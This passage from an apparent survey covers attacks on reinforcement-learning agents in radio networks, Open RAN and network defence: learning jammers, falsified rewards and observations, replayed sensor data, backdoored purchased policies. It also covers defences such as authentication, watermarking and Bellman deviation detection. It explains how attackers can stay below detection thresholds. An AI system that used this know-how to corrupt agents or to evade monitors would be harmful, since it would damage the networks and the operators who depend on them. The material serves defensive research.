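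The jammer moved three times during the simulation. When it moved closer to the transmitter, the reward dropped suddenly, then recovered quickly as the transmitter learned to use less power. The learning transmitter averaged about 1.8 bits per second per hertz, compared with 0.02 for a transmitter fixed at full power, which is a weak baseline. In a test with two channels and a different measure of throughput, the learning transmitter achieved only about twice as much as one that changed channels periodically.

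This jammer reacts to the transmitter but does not learn, so the transmitter can find a policy that works until the jammer moves. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that many earlier studies made the problem even easier by assuming that the jammer does not react to the transmitter at all. Policies trained under that assumption fail against a jammer that adapts.

### A jammer that learns the agent's habits

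Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a jammer that is itself a reinforcement learning agent. The victim, an actor-critic agent with neural networks for both the actor and the critic, chooses one of 16 channels in each time slot. Only two channels are good at any moment, and the good pair moves through the channels in a fixed order, advancing with probability 0.95 and otherwise staying put. The victim observes only whether its chosen channel was good, receives a reward of 1 if it was and −1 if it wasn't, and must infer the pattern from its last 16 observations.

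Without jamming, the trained victim chose a good channel about 95% of the time, or more than 85% of the time if it explored at random in one slot in ten. Random guessing would find a good channel 12.5% of the time.

The jammer can jam one channel per slot and has to choose it at the same time as the victim chooses its own. It does not know the channel pattern or the victim's policy, but after each slot it learns whether they chose the same channel and whether the victim's transmission succeeded. It first trains by listening, without interfering, while the victim follows a stable policy.

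Once the attack started, the exploring victim's accuracy fell to an average of 14%. It stayed at or below 20% about 80% of the time, although the victim kept learning. This was partly because the jammer stopped jamming whenever the victim began to recover, or after 2,000 slots at most, so that the victim would return to its earlier behavior instead of completing a new policy. The jammer then retrained for 200 slots and attacked again.

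A test with a limited power budget separates the harm from direct interference from the harm caused by the victim's worse choices. The jammer could transmit in at most 30% of slots, yet the victim's accuracy fell to 34.6%. Direct interference could spoil at most 30% of transmissions, which would have left accuracy at about 55%. The further drop of about 20 points must come from worse choices by the victim. It records a jammed good channel as a bad one, so it loses track of the pattern and also trains on the error. Most bursts of jamming lasted only a few slots, and none lasted more than ten.

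The researchers then tested three defences against the jammer without the power limit.

| Defence | How the victim chooses a channel | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows its learned policy, with 10% exploration | 14% |
| Controlled randomness | Chooses at random among its top-ranked channels, and adjusts the odds to its recent accuracy | 39% |
| Two dissimilar policies | Switches policy when accuracy drops below a threshold | About 52% |
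| Imitation of the jammer | Trains its own copy of the jammer and picks at random when the copy predicts a hit | About 90% |

The imitation defence did so well partly because the model has two good channels and the attacker can jam only one. Its predictions matched the real jammer's choice 82% of the time. The design assumes that the attacker also uses an actor-critic agent, though it still worked when its copy of the attacker had a different network size or reward. Controlled randomness assumes less about the attacker, but it reached 39% only when the victim could tell whether a jammed channel would otherwise have been good, and about 30% when it could not.

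The two dissimilar policies also helped distinguish an attack from a change in the environment. Under jamming, their accuracy fluctuated around 55%. When the researchers changed the order in which channels became good, accuracy fell almost to zero because neither policy fitted the new pattern. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest trying these policies first when accuracy drops. The victim then switches to the imitation defence if accuracy recovers and retrains if it doesn't.

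### Retraining until the agent stops transmitting

Retraining a learning agent in response to jamming can make matters worse. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated two transmitter-receiver pairs sharing four channels whose quality varies over time. Each transmitter uses a copy of the same deep Q-network to decide whether to transmit and, if so, on which channel and at which of five power levels. The reward is the sum of the two pairs' data rates. The jammer, also a deep Q-network, can jam two channels at once at the transmitters' maximum power and overhears the pairs' data rates.

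After training for 20,000 slots, less than 5% of the victims' own training time, the jammer cut the sum rate from about 8.4 to below 1.5. It did nearly as much damage as an ideal jammer that always hits the victims' channels, and much more than jamming two channels at random.

When the victims retrained under attack, the sum rate began to oscillate and eventually collapsed, because the agents learned to stay silent. With two channels jammed and the others unreliable, the sum rate was often high when only one pair transmitted. Agents therefore earned a good reward for not transmitting, and they learned to choose it far too often. The collapse came about 500,000 slots after retraining began in one run and about 1.45 million slots after in another.

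The proposed defence collects policies during retraining. The central computer saved 72 versions of the network and, from those saved before the collapse, selected the eight whose patterns of switching channels differed most. The users then rotated through the eight, training each only briefly before loading the next. This raised the average sum rate above 5, which is about 60% of its normal value and higher than the victims achieved against random jamming with no defence.

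The improvement took a long time. The jammer began attacking at slot 50,000 and the ensemble was ready at slot 1,550,000, but the sum rate did not rise sharply until about slot 2,400,000, after the users had started their second cycle through the policies. The delay from the start of the attack to this rise would be about nine minutes with slots of 0.23 milliseconds, a length used in 5G networks, or about 13 hours with slots of 20 milliseconds. An operator would want to collect the policies in advance using a simulated jammer, but those policies might work less well against the real one.

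Recent work continues to use jammers that learn. In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025), the jammer sees the global state of the network, and its reward is the negative of the victims' throughput. It did significantly more damage than random or fixed jamming, but few real attackers could see the whole network.

### Network slicing in 5G

In network slicing, mobile operators divide a cell's spectrum into resource blocks and assign them to services with different needs, such as video or industrial sensors. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing with Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) simulated a base station that uses Q-learning to assign 11 blocks to requests from three users. Each request has a weight between 1 and 5, which the base station receives as a reward for serving it. If an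 attacker jams a block assigned to a request, the request fails and the reward is zero.

The attacker listens to learn which blocks are in use and can jam between one and five of them at a time. When a transmission fails, the user's device sends a short negative acknowledgement, which the attacker only has to detect, not decode. The attacker counts the failed requests and uses Q-learning to choose the blocks whose loss causes the most failures over time. The table compares this attacker with one that picks blocks at random. The normal average reward is 3.032. Each attack lasted 10,000 slots, or 2.3 seconds.

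| Blocks jammed at once | Learned: largest drop in reward | Learned: slots to recover | Random: largest drop in reward | Random: slots to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1,038 | 0.994 | 1,186 |
| 2 | 1.801 | 1,191 | 1.486 | 1,114 |
| 3 | 1.957 | 1,548 | 1.835 | 1,112 |
| 4 | 2.014 | 2,086 | 2.072 | 1,097 |
| 5 | 2.714 | 2,038 | 2.254 | 1,139 |

The drops and recovery times are for the period after the jamming stopped. Learning which blocks to jam increased the largest drop most when the attacker jammed one or five blocks, and made little difference with three or four. Recovery took longer after the learned attack when it jammed two or more blocks, and nearly twice as long when it jammed four or five. A third attacker always jammed the blocks where jamming had the greatest immediate effect. It became less effective during the attack because the base station learned to avoid the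 blocks it predictably chose.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage outlasts the jamming, but their way of measuring recovery exaggerates how long it lasts. They count the base station as recovered when its average reward over the past 1,000 slots returns to normal. This average would take about 1,000 slots to catch up even if the reward itself returned to normal the moment the jamming stopped, so recovery times near 1,000 slots are not evidence of lasting harm.

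The same correction applies to the reported total loss after the attack, which is 1,410 for the learned attacker with five blocks. If the shortfall was steady at the end of the attack, a drop of 2.714 that fades evenly over 1,000 slots adds up to 1,357 even if the attack did no lasting harm. By this rough estimate, the actual loss after the jamming stopped was about 53, less than the base station normally earns in 20 slots. The recovery times of about 2,000 slots, just under half a second, suggest that a small shortfall lingered.

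One of the defences freezes the Q-table when the average reward drops by 10%. With four or five blocks jammed, this shortened recovery to about 1,000 slots, the shortest the measure allows. But with two to four blocks jammed, the largest drop was greater than with no defence, probably because a frozen agent cannot learn to avoid the jammer. Choosing at random among equally good assignments worked better on the whole. With five blocks jammed, it reduced the largest drop from 2.714 to 2.198. Its recovery times were erratic, at 2,668 slots with two blocks jammed and 999 with three, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance.

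### A learning agent that defends a computer network

An agent that defends a network against intruders also gets its feedback from the system under attack. In Han, Rubinstein and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), the agent works through a central controller that can reconfigure every switch. The researchers emulated a network of 32 nodes and 48 links with real controller software. An intruder spreads from three compromised nodes towards a critical server. The agent sees which nodes appear compromised and which links are on, and can isolate and patch a node, reconnect it, or move the server. When nothing interfered with training, a Double DQN agent learned to save 21 nodes and an actor-critic agent called A3C learned to save 20.

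The attacker first reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards used in training, choosing the reversals that most increased the learner's error. This delayed the Double DQN, sometimes considerably, but it still learned the best actions. A possible reason is that reversing 5% of rewards evenly across all states and actions would shrink the average rewards by only 10% and leave their ranking unchanged.

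Falsified observations did far more harm. At every step, the attacker reported one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy, so only two of the 80 numbers in the agent's observation were wrong. The attacker could read the agent's neural network and chose the two nodes whose false reports would make the agent least likely to take the action it otherwise preferred. Under this attack, Double DQN saved an average of only 3.3 nodes and A3C 4.9.

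An attacker is unlikely to control the reports from every node, so Han and colleagues also limited the attacker's choice to two nodes for each kind of error. The agents still saved fewer than half as many nodes as before. Attackers who could not read the agent's network and trained a substitute instead did almost as well. Falsifying only the first three steps of each training episode was less effective but still harmful.

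To counter the attack, the researchers raised positive rewards by 5% whenever the agent chose an action based on what it had learned rather than to explore. This encouraged the agent to repeat actions that had worked before the attacker interfered, and made it much less vulnerable. They tested the defence against only one version of the attack, by an attacker who did not know about it. The agents are also several generations old. But the experiment gives a reason to protect observations at least as carefully as rewards, particularly when a compromised machine reports on its own condition.

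### Recent evidence from Open RAN test beds

Newer experiments use more realistic equipment, especially in Open RAN, a design for mobile networks in which components from different suppliers communicate over standard interfaces. A central controller runs third-party applications called xApps, which receive performance reports from base stations over the E2 interface and send back commands within 10 milliseconds to one second. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning as the dominant method for creating xApp policies, and notes that operators increasingly buy these policies already trained because training them is expensive. A purchased policy may contain a backdoor, which is behaviour hidden by its supplier. But jamming cannot change what the policy has learned if it is not trained further after purchase.

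False reports can still make a fixed policy act wrongly. In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) describe an xApp that assigns spectrum according to reported throughput. If it allows one resource block for every 10 megabits per second, a report that understates a user's throughput by 30 megabits per second makes it assign three extra blocks. They judge the danger greatest for xApps that move users between cells or switch cells off to save energy, because false reports could then disconnect many users. They reached this ranking by analysis, without attacking a working network.

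Researchers have tested some attacks on real equipment. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) used a real-world test bed and emulation to attack both an xApp that classifies interference and a slower application that saves power. The attacks altered the applications' inputs and worked even against models trained to resist such changes. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), an untrusted cell misleads an xApp that steers traffic between cells.

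A test bed can also show how much delay a defence adds. Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN*, combined a working controller with a commercial network emulator. Their software inspects messages, looks for falsified reports and checks that each xApp is unaltered. It added less than 80 milliseconds with 500 users. That is acceptable for a one-second control loop, but a delay close to 80 milliseconds would be too long for the fastest loops. Encryption also adds overhead. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which reviews experiments in this field, cites 57 extra bytes per packet on E2, plus the time needed to encrypt.

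These test-bed studies concern attacks on trained models or the detection of false data. They show that false reports can mislead realistic controllers, but they do not measure what an online learner would learn from such reports. The evidence on that question still comes from simulations and the emulated network of 2018.

### What the jamming simulations leave out

The simulated jammers get unusually good information. In the 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, the jammer learns after every slot whether it guessed the victim's channel and whether the transmission succeeded. In the 2021 study, the jammer overhears the data rates. A real jammer has to infer these things from weak signals, and may be unable to listen and transmit at the same time. Detecting a negative acknowledgement, as the jammer does in the slicing study, is less demanding.

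In all four simulations with detailed results, the agent also gets reliable feedback on how each transmission went. On a real link, that feedback often travels back by radio, so a jammer can block it as well and leave the agent with a missing reward.

The radio models are simple. Channels in the 2020 study are either good or bad, and signals in the 2025 study by Sagduyu and colleagues weaken only with distance, without the reflections and obstacles that make real reception fluctuate. The 2021 study includes such fluctuations, but has only two pairs of users. Other users in a busy network also cause interference, which makes an attack harder to recognise. In the 2020 and 2021 studies, the researchers tested the defences by starting them at a fixed time, and assumed that the victims had already noticed the attack. In the slicing study, the base station must detect the attack before it freezes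 its Q-table, but in a busy network a 10% drop in average reward could have other causes.

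## Checking whether the feedback can be trusted

Many of the defences described so far start only after someone has noticed the attack. An agent can look for signs of an attack by checking that each message came from the right sender, unaltered and on time. It can also check that the values in the message fit what it has learned about the equipment. The first kind of check is the better place to start because it requires no knowledge of how the equipment behaves.

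### What codes, sequence numbers and time stamps rule out

A message authentication code is a short number that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver has the same key, repeats the computation and rejects the message if the result differs. An attacker without the key cannot compute the right code for an altered or invented message. In the tank example, someone who changes a reward from −5 to −0.5 in transit would also have to guess the code for the altered message.

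A valid code does not show when the sensor sent the message. An attacker can record a genuine "N" and send it again while the tank is at the high level (H), and the code will still be valid. The sensor therefore numbers its messages and includes the number when it computes the code. The agent can then discard repeats, restore the right order and detect gaps. It can detect a gap only when a later message arrives, so it also needs a timer to notice an outage while it lasts.

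Sequence numbers do not limit delay. If an attacker holds back every reading from the tank by one step, the numbers still arrive in order and without gaps, but the average reward under the fixed policy falls from −0.5 to −1.75. If each reading has a time stamp, the agent can reject readings older than a set limit. Shorter delays still pass, so the limit should be shorter than the time in which the equipment can change significantly.

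| Check | What the receiver can detect | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication code | Altered or invented messages | Genuine messages that the attacker repeats or delays |
| Sequence number | Repeats, changes of order, gaps | Delays that preserve the order |
| Time stamp | Messages older than the limit | Delays shorter than the limit |
| Timer | Silence | Nothing, but the cause of the silence remains unknown |

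None of these checks stops jamming or detects a false signal at the sensor. Mizrahi (2014), in *Time Protocol Security Requirements*, reaches similar conclusions for protocols that synchronise clocks over a network. A man-in-the-middle attacker without the keys can still remove or delay packets, and can overload a receiver by making it check the codes on fake messages. An attacker who has the keys can also forge messages, so a code can be trusted only if the devices that store its key are secure.

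Time stamps also depend on accurate clocks. To set its clock, a device usually sends a request to a reference clock and assumes that the reply took as long as the request. If an attacker delays only the replies, by two seconds, the device sets its clock one second slow, and a reading that is one second late then looks fresh. Encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to read or change the messages. The device can limit the error by rejecting slow exchanges, since the error is never more than half the round-trip time. Mizrahi suggests comparing several clocks or network paths and ignoring one that differs markedly from the rest, but some networks have too few paths to do this.

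An agent can also check how recent a reading is without a shared clock. If each reading includes the number of the latest command the equipment received, the sensor cannot have taken the reading before that command arrived. The agent knows when it sent the command, so it can use its own clock to set an upper limit on the reading's age.

Designers do not have to build most of these checks themselves. *The Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, by Rescorla, Tschofenig and Modadugu, specifies an internet standard for applications that cannot wait for lost messages to be sent again. DTLS encrypts and authenticates each message and includes a sequence number with it. The receiver can keep a window of recent numbers and discard any message that is a repeat or too old for the window.

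Replay detection in DTLS is optional, and it discards messages silently, so an operator who wants to know about replay attempts has to log them separately. DTLS also does not recover lost data or put reordered data back in sequence. The agent's software must still match each reward to its action by a step number inside the message, because checking only the order did not stop Sarkar and colleagues' attack.

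### Adding a code to old equipment

Many industrial devices predate these protocols, and their message formats have no room for an authentication code. Wolleswinkel and Ferrari (2026), in *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme*, put the code inside the reading. The sensor computes the code from the reading's leading bits and a key that changes with every message, then writes it over the last few bits. The existing controller still works, but with a less precise reading.

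In a simulation of a hydroelectric turbine whose sensors report ten times a second, overwriting four bits of each 16-bit floating-point reading raised the worst-case effect of disturbances by about 2%. With 16-bit fixed-point readings, which had less precision to spare, overwriting four bits caused a more than 800-fold increase in the volume of the calculated region in which the turbine's state fluctuates. The scheme detected both a replay of readings from ten steps earlier and a bias that pulled each reading slightly towards a fixed value.

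A four-bit code is easy to guess. The receiver also tries the next few keys in case messages were lost, and Wolleswinkel and Ferrari's formula gives an attacker about a 12% chance of guessing right per message with the simulation's settings. The chance of five correct guesses in a row is about 1 in 38,000. That may be low enough to protect a fixed controller, which recovers from one bad reading, but a single message can do lasting damage to a learner. A learner needs a longer code, or at least a limit on the values it accepts.

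Packet loss can look like an attack in this scheme. When the simulated link lost 20% of its messages at random, the receiver found the right key again after one or two losses, but three in a row caused a false alarm. At that loss rate, a run of three occurs after 155 messages on average, or about 16 seconds. A jammer could cause such a run at will. DTLS avoids this problem because each message carries a number that shows the message's place in the sequence.

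The turbine's controller keeps using readings that fail the check, because Wolleswinkel and Ferrari put continuous operation first. A learning agent can use a doubtful reading to choose its next command, if that is safer than having no reading, but exclude it from its learning updates.

### Watermarking commands to detect a replay

Sequence numbers do not help if the attacker controls the sensor's computer, because the replayed values then arrive with new numbers and valid codes. Watermarking can still reveal the replay. The agent adds a small, secret random signal, the watermark, to its commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. Recorded readings contain only the response to an earlier watermark.

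Suppose a model predicts each reading with a random error of variance σ², and the watermark has variance s² and shifts the next reading by its own size. With genuine readings, the agent includes the watermark in its prediction, so the variance of the error stays at σ². During a replay, the reading reflects the old watermark and the prediction reflects the current one. Both now contribute to the error, and its variance rises to

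σ² + 2s²

A watermark as strong as the noise (s = σ) triples the variance. A watermark half as strong raises it by only 50%, which makes detection slower, but it also disturbs the equipment less. Without a watermark, an attacker who replays readings from a similar period of operation leaves the variance unchanged. This calculation is exact only for linear systems, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that extending it to nonlinear ones is not straightforward.

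The agent in the tank example already produces a watermark when it explores. Suppose an attacker replays the normal sequence of N and H while the agent waits and drains in step with it. When the agent explores by draining at the normal level (N), the next reading should be N, but the recording shows H. One such action is enough to expose the replay, and it reduces discounted reward by 0.526. This works only if the attacker cannot read the commands, because a man-in-the-middle who reads them and knows how the tank works can report the expected level every time.

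*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm. The attacker replaces the camera images with a recording but cannot see the watermark. A neural network compresses each image into 64 numbers, and a second network predicts the next four sets of numbers from the commands actually sent. The detector adds up the differences between the predicted and observed numbers over time, so a small but persistent mismatch eventually counts as evidence of an attack. A policy trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the watermark's strength.

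The detector caught the replay in 29 of 30 runs with the watermark and in none without it. The median delay with the watermark was 1.23 seconds, and in the remaining run the detector had already raised an alarm before the attack began. The watermark also caused false alarms in 6 of 30 runs without an attack, compared with none when it was absent. The robot's control policy stayed fixed throughout. An online learner would also need to record the command it actually sent, including the watermark, or it would credit the result to the wrong action.

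Watermarks can also go into the timing of packets. *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026) tested the link between a controller and a robot. Flooding the link was easy to notice because variation in packet delay rose from less than 1 millisecond to about 6, and packet loss also increased. A man-in-the-middle who only relayed the traffic left both measures almost unchanged. A watermark in the intervals between packets, checked over five-second windows, revealed active injection in all 20 tests and caused a false alarm in one of 20 tests with legitimate traffic. If that false-alarm rate held in practice, an operator would get 36 false alarms an hour.

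### Bellman Deviation Detection

A man-in-the-middle who can read the agent's commands can simulate how the equipment would respond to each one and send the agent the result as feedback. In *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Rani and Franceschetti propose a way to detect errors in that simulation. Their attacker first listens and estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and action, then takes over the equipment and sends the agent states drawn from this estimate. The agent has no model of the equipment, but it has learned Q-values from clean feedback and knows an upper bound ε on their error.

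Bellman Deviation Detection works as follows:

1. After each step, the agent computes the deviation Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed.
2. The agent averages the deviations separately for each pair of state and action, which smooths out random rewards and transitions.
3. It drops the pairs it has visited too rarely for a reliable average.
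4. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, ignoring the sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε.

The threshold is the largest average that the agent's own errors can cause. Every average would tend to zero if there were no attack and the Q-values were perfect. An error in Q(s, a) can shift an average by up to ε, and errors in the values of the next states can shift it by up to γε more.

The attacker's errors shift the averages further. For each pair, the value drift is the difference between the expected value of r + γV(s′) in the real equipment and in the attacker's simulation. Let Φ be the smallest drift over all pairs. The agent's own errors might cancel up to (1 + γ)ε of it, so detection is certain in the long run only if what remains still exceeds the threshold:

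Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because it requires the attacker's model to be worse than the agent's Q-values. If the attacker is active only a fraction ν of the time, genuine feedback reduces the drift, and the condition becomes νΦ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

With a discount factor of 0.4 and an error limit of 0.1, the alarm threshold is 1.4 × 0.1 = 0.14. Detection is guaranteed only if the drift exceeds 0.28 for a constant attack, or 0.28/0.25 = 1.12 for an attack active in a quarter of the steps. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and r + γV(s′) differs by 2.8 between them. The attacker's estimate of the probabilities would then have to be wrong by more than 10 percentage points for the constant attack to be certain of detection, and by more than 40 for the intermittent one.

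The condition uses the smallest drift because the guarantee has to hold whatever policy the agent follows. If the attacker simulates even one pair perfectly, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. The alarm may still go off, since a large average for any one pair is enough to trigger it.

### How long the agent has to learn

Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk over 11 positions. The agent tries to step left, stay or step right, but ends up one or two positions off target 40% of the time. The reward is 5 in the middle and falls by 1 with each position towards the ends. In the first test, the agent had learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average deviation settled above the threshold during an attack and stayed below it otherwise.

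They then varied both learning times, running 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually failed. This agrees with their theorem that the learning time the agent needs grows in proportion to the attacker's, because both sides' errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data. They also prove that no detection method can do fundamentally better.

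The constant of proportionality, and so the required learning time, grows with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. This expression is about 9 for the γ of 0.4 used in the simulation but 3,610 for a γ of 0.9. An agent that plans further ahead may therefore need hundreds of times as much clean experience to detect the same attacker.

The guarantees hold only as the number of visits goes to infinity, so they do not give a false-alarm rate for a run of limited length. A rough calculation shows how many visits a pair might need. Suppose the Q-values are exact, the threshold is 0.14, and individual deviations vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. After 50 visits, the average for one pair has about a one in three chance of exceeding the threshold. After 800 visits, the chance is less than 1 in 10,000. The random walk has 33 pairs, and if each has 800 visits, the chance that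 at least one average exceeds the threshold is about 1 in 400.

Long averages also delay the alarm. If a pair has had 10,000 clean visits and an attack then causes a drift of 1, the average takes about 1,600 more visits to reach 0.14. Averaging over a short window of recent visits would speed up detection but bring back the false alarms.

### What the method detects on the tank

The alarm threshold for the tank is 0.19, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an error limit of 0.1. The table gives the size of the deviation in several situations, for an agent that learned the correct Q-values beforehand and for one that learned in the situation itself.

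| Situation | Pair that shows it | Learned beforehand | Learned in the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker blocks overflow penalties, agent fills in zeros | Wait in H | 5 | 0 |
| Attacker changes the overflow penalty to −0.5 | Wait in H | 4.5 | 0 |
| Attacker always reports N and replaces overflow penalties with 0 | Wait in N | 0.474 | 0 |
| Attacker simulates the tank perfectly | None | 0 | 0 |
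| No attack, but a worn valve raises the penalty for draining to 1.5 | Drain in H | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent expects waiting in H to be worth −9.737, but it receives 0 and a next state worth −5.263. The deviation is −9.737 − 0 + 0.9 × 5.263 = −5, which is the missing penalty. If the attacker was already blocking penalties when the agent started learning, the agent's value for waiting in H is 0, which fits the false feedback exactly. An agent therefore needs to learn for a while on a link the operator has good reason to trust.

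The agent must also compare its feedback with a saved copy of the Q-values. If it instead uses the table it keeps updating, with a step size of 0.1, the first blocked penalty produces a deviation of 5, the next 4.5, and after 22 the deviation is below 0.5. By then the agent prefers to wait in H. If the method ignores state-action pairs with fewer than 50 visits, the alarm comes after the policy has changed. A lower minimum is worth some false alarms for a pair that the agent rarely tries but that could cause serious damage.

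An attacker who simulates the system perfectly leaves no deviation to detect. The tank is so regular that an attacker can do this after seeing each action once at each level. Authentication still works against this attacker unless they have the keys.

The method also needs a finite number of states, each of which the agent visits many times. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous states and neural networks to future work. A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so an agent that learns from images would have to group similar ones before averaging. No theorem yet covers the errors that grouping adds.

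### Telling an attack from drift or packet loss

The attack in the third row makes the tank overflow at every step, yet it causes a slightly smaller deviation than the worn valve in the last row. With an error limit of 0.25, the threshold would be 0.475, and the agent would raise an alarm about the valve but not the attack. Any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the valve, because the size of the deviation shows how much the feedback has changed but not why. Rani and Franceschetti list detecting ordinary drift as an open problem.

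Evidence from outside the suspect feedback can help identify why it changed. If every message passes its authentication check and the keys are safe, the change must come from the equipment, the sensor or the sensor's surroundings. A second sensor or an inspection can then help determine which. A watermark added to the commands also helps distinguish wear from a replayed recording, because a worn valve still responds to each command, though less efficiently, and a recording does not.

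Jamming and ordinary radio trouble are harder to separate because both cause failures. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that uses only the acknowledgements sent by users' devices. It reports jamming when the average error rate over the last N blocks of data exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is low, the detector mistakes normal changes in the channel for jamming. A large N reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss short attacks. In the test scenario, with N = 10,000, the detector found more than half the jamming. It usually missed very weak jamming, which did hardly any harm.

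No single window length suits every attack. Suppose 10% of blocks normally fail, independently of each other, and the alarm threshold is 15%. With a window of 100 blocks, chance alone pushes the failure rate above the threshold about 4% of the time. With 1,000 blocks it almost never does, but a burst of jamming that destroys 50 blocks in a row raises the average rate only to 14.5%, so the alarm can miss it. The same burst raises the average rate in the shorter window to 55%. Using both windows at once, with a much higher threshold for the short one, would catch the burst without the frequent false alarms.

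If an operator checks for as long as the system runs, even a small chance of a false alarm at each check adds up. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a test that limits the total chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The operator fixes a reference rate for some suspicious event, such as an episode with an unusually large deviation. Suppose this rate is 5% and the test looks for a rise to 20%. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.20/0.05 = 4 after each episode with the event and by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.842 after each episode without it. The full method averages the scores for many possible higher rates.

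At the reference rate, the score stays the same on average, because 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. It therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs and even if the episodes depend on each other. If the event rate rises to 20%, the score reaches 100 after about 33 episodes.

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while the rate of events without an attack stays at or below the reference rate. If wear raises the rate of events to 10%, the score grows by about 16% per episode on average, even without an attack. The operator can allow for drift by choosing a higher reference rate in advance, but an attacker can then cause as many events as were allowed for drift without setting off the alarm.

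Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare because they use different units. *Stochastic Tube-based Model Predictive Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports no missed attacks and one false alarm in 100 simulations in which false data arrived alongside ordinary disturbances. Its detector relied on the statistical pattern of past attacks, which a new attacker may not follow. The robot-arm detector gave false alarms in 20% of clean runs.

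The share of alarms that are real depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the false-alarm rate. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, and a detector catches 97% of attacks but also raises an alarm in 20% of clean runs, only about one alarm in 200 is real. An operator will soon ignore such alarms, and an agent that stops learning at every alarm will lose a fifth of its clean runs.

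## Learning when part of the feedback is false

An attacker who stays below every detection threshold can keep falsifying a small share of the feedback. The agent then needs a learning method under which a small corruption budget can cause only a small loss. Ordinary Q-learning lacks this property, because a single false reward, if large enough, can permanently change its policy.

### Means, medians and range checks

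Suppose the agent in the tank example has recorded 100 rewards for waiting at the high level (H). The true reward was −5 each time, but an attacker changed 20 of them to +20. The mean is (80 × (−5) + 20 × 20)/100 = 0, well above the threshold of −0.526, so the agent lets the tank overflow. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, is still −5. The attacker would have to falsify at least half the rewards to change it, no matter how extreme the false values were.

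Robust statistics is the study of estimates that a minority of false data cannot move far. One such estimate is the trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Dropping the 20 highest and 20 lowest of the 100 rewards here leaves 60 values of −5, so the trimmed mean is −5.

A range check that accepts only values between −5 and 0 would also stop this attack. The table shows what share of one action's rewards the attacker must falsify to change the agent's choice.

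| Attacker's aim | Mean, no range check | Mean, range check | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make waiting in H look better than draining | One large enough value | About 90% | More than 50% |
| Make draining in N look better than waiting | One large enough value | More than 20% | More than 50% |

In H, the attacker must replace about 90% of the −5s with zeros, the same share as when blocking penalties. At the normal level (N), the true reward for waiting is 0, the highest possible. Draining becomes the better choice once the average for waiting falls below −1, which happens when just over one message in five carries a false −5. The mean with a range check therefore protects H better than the median does, but N less well.

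Q-learning with a fixed step size computes a running average in which older rewards gradually lose weight. To make it more robust, the agent can store its recent rewards for each state and action and use their median in place of the latest reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ median of stored rewards for (s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the agent stores 21 rewards for each pair, a single false reward of +40 has no effect, though it is enough to make the ordinary agent wait in H. The attacker needs 11 false rewards among the 21.

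But the attacker can concentrate those false rewards on one state-action pair. In 1,000 steps, a trained agent that explores on one visit in ten will wait in H only about 50 times. By falsifying 26 of those rewards, the attacker controls a majority for that pair while changing only 2.6% of all reward messages. Anyone who claims that a method tolerates a certain share of false rewards should therefore say whether the share applies to all messages or to each state-action pair.

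Taking the median of rewards also does not protect against false next states. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes corrupted bandit problems as simpler than corrupted reinforcement learning because a bandit has no transitions to falsify.

Zhang (2021), in *Adversarial Learning in Sequential Decisionmaking*, gives two more reasons why robust learning is harder online than on stored data. The distribution of the data changes as the agent's policy changes, so unusual values may not come from an attack. The agent also has to explore, and false feedback can mislead it about which actions to try. Zhang tested FPG, a method that filters its training data, on a simulated running robot. Under attack, the robot learned to run forwards with FPG but backwards with the standard algorithm TRPO.

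### Regret that grows with the corruption

A guarantee for the whole run has to cover exploration as well as estimation. Lykouris and colleagues began this line of research with *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019). Their agent learns over T episodes, and in some of them the attacker replaces the true rewards and transition probabilities with false ones. The corruption, C, is the number of such episodes. Later papers instead add up the sizes of the changes, so smaller changes count for less.

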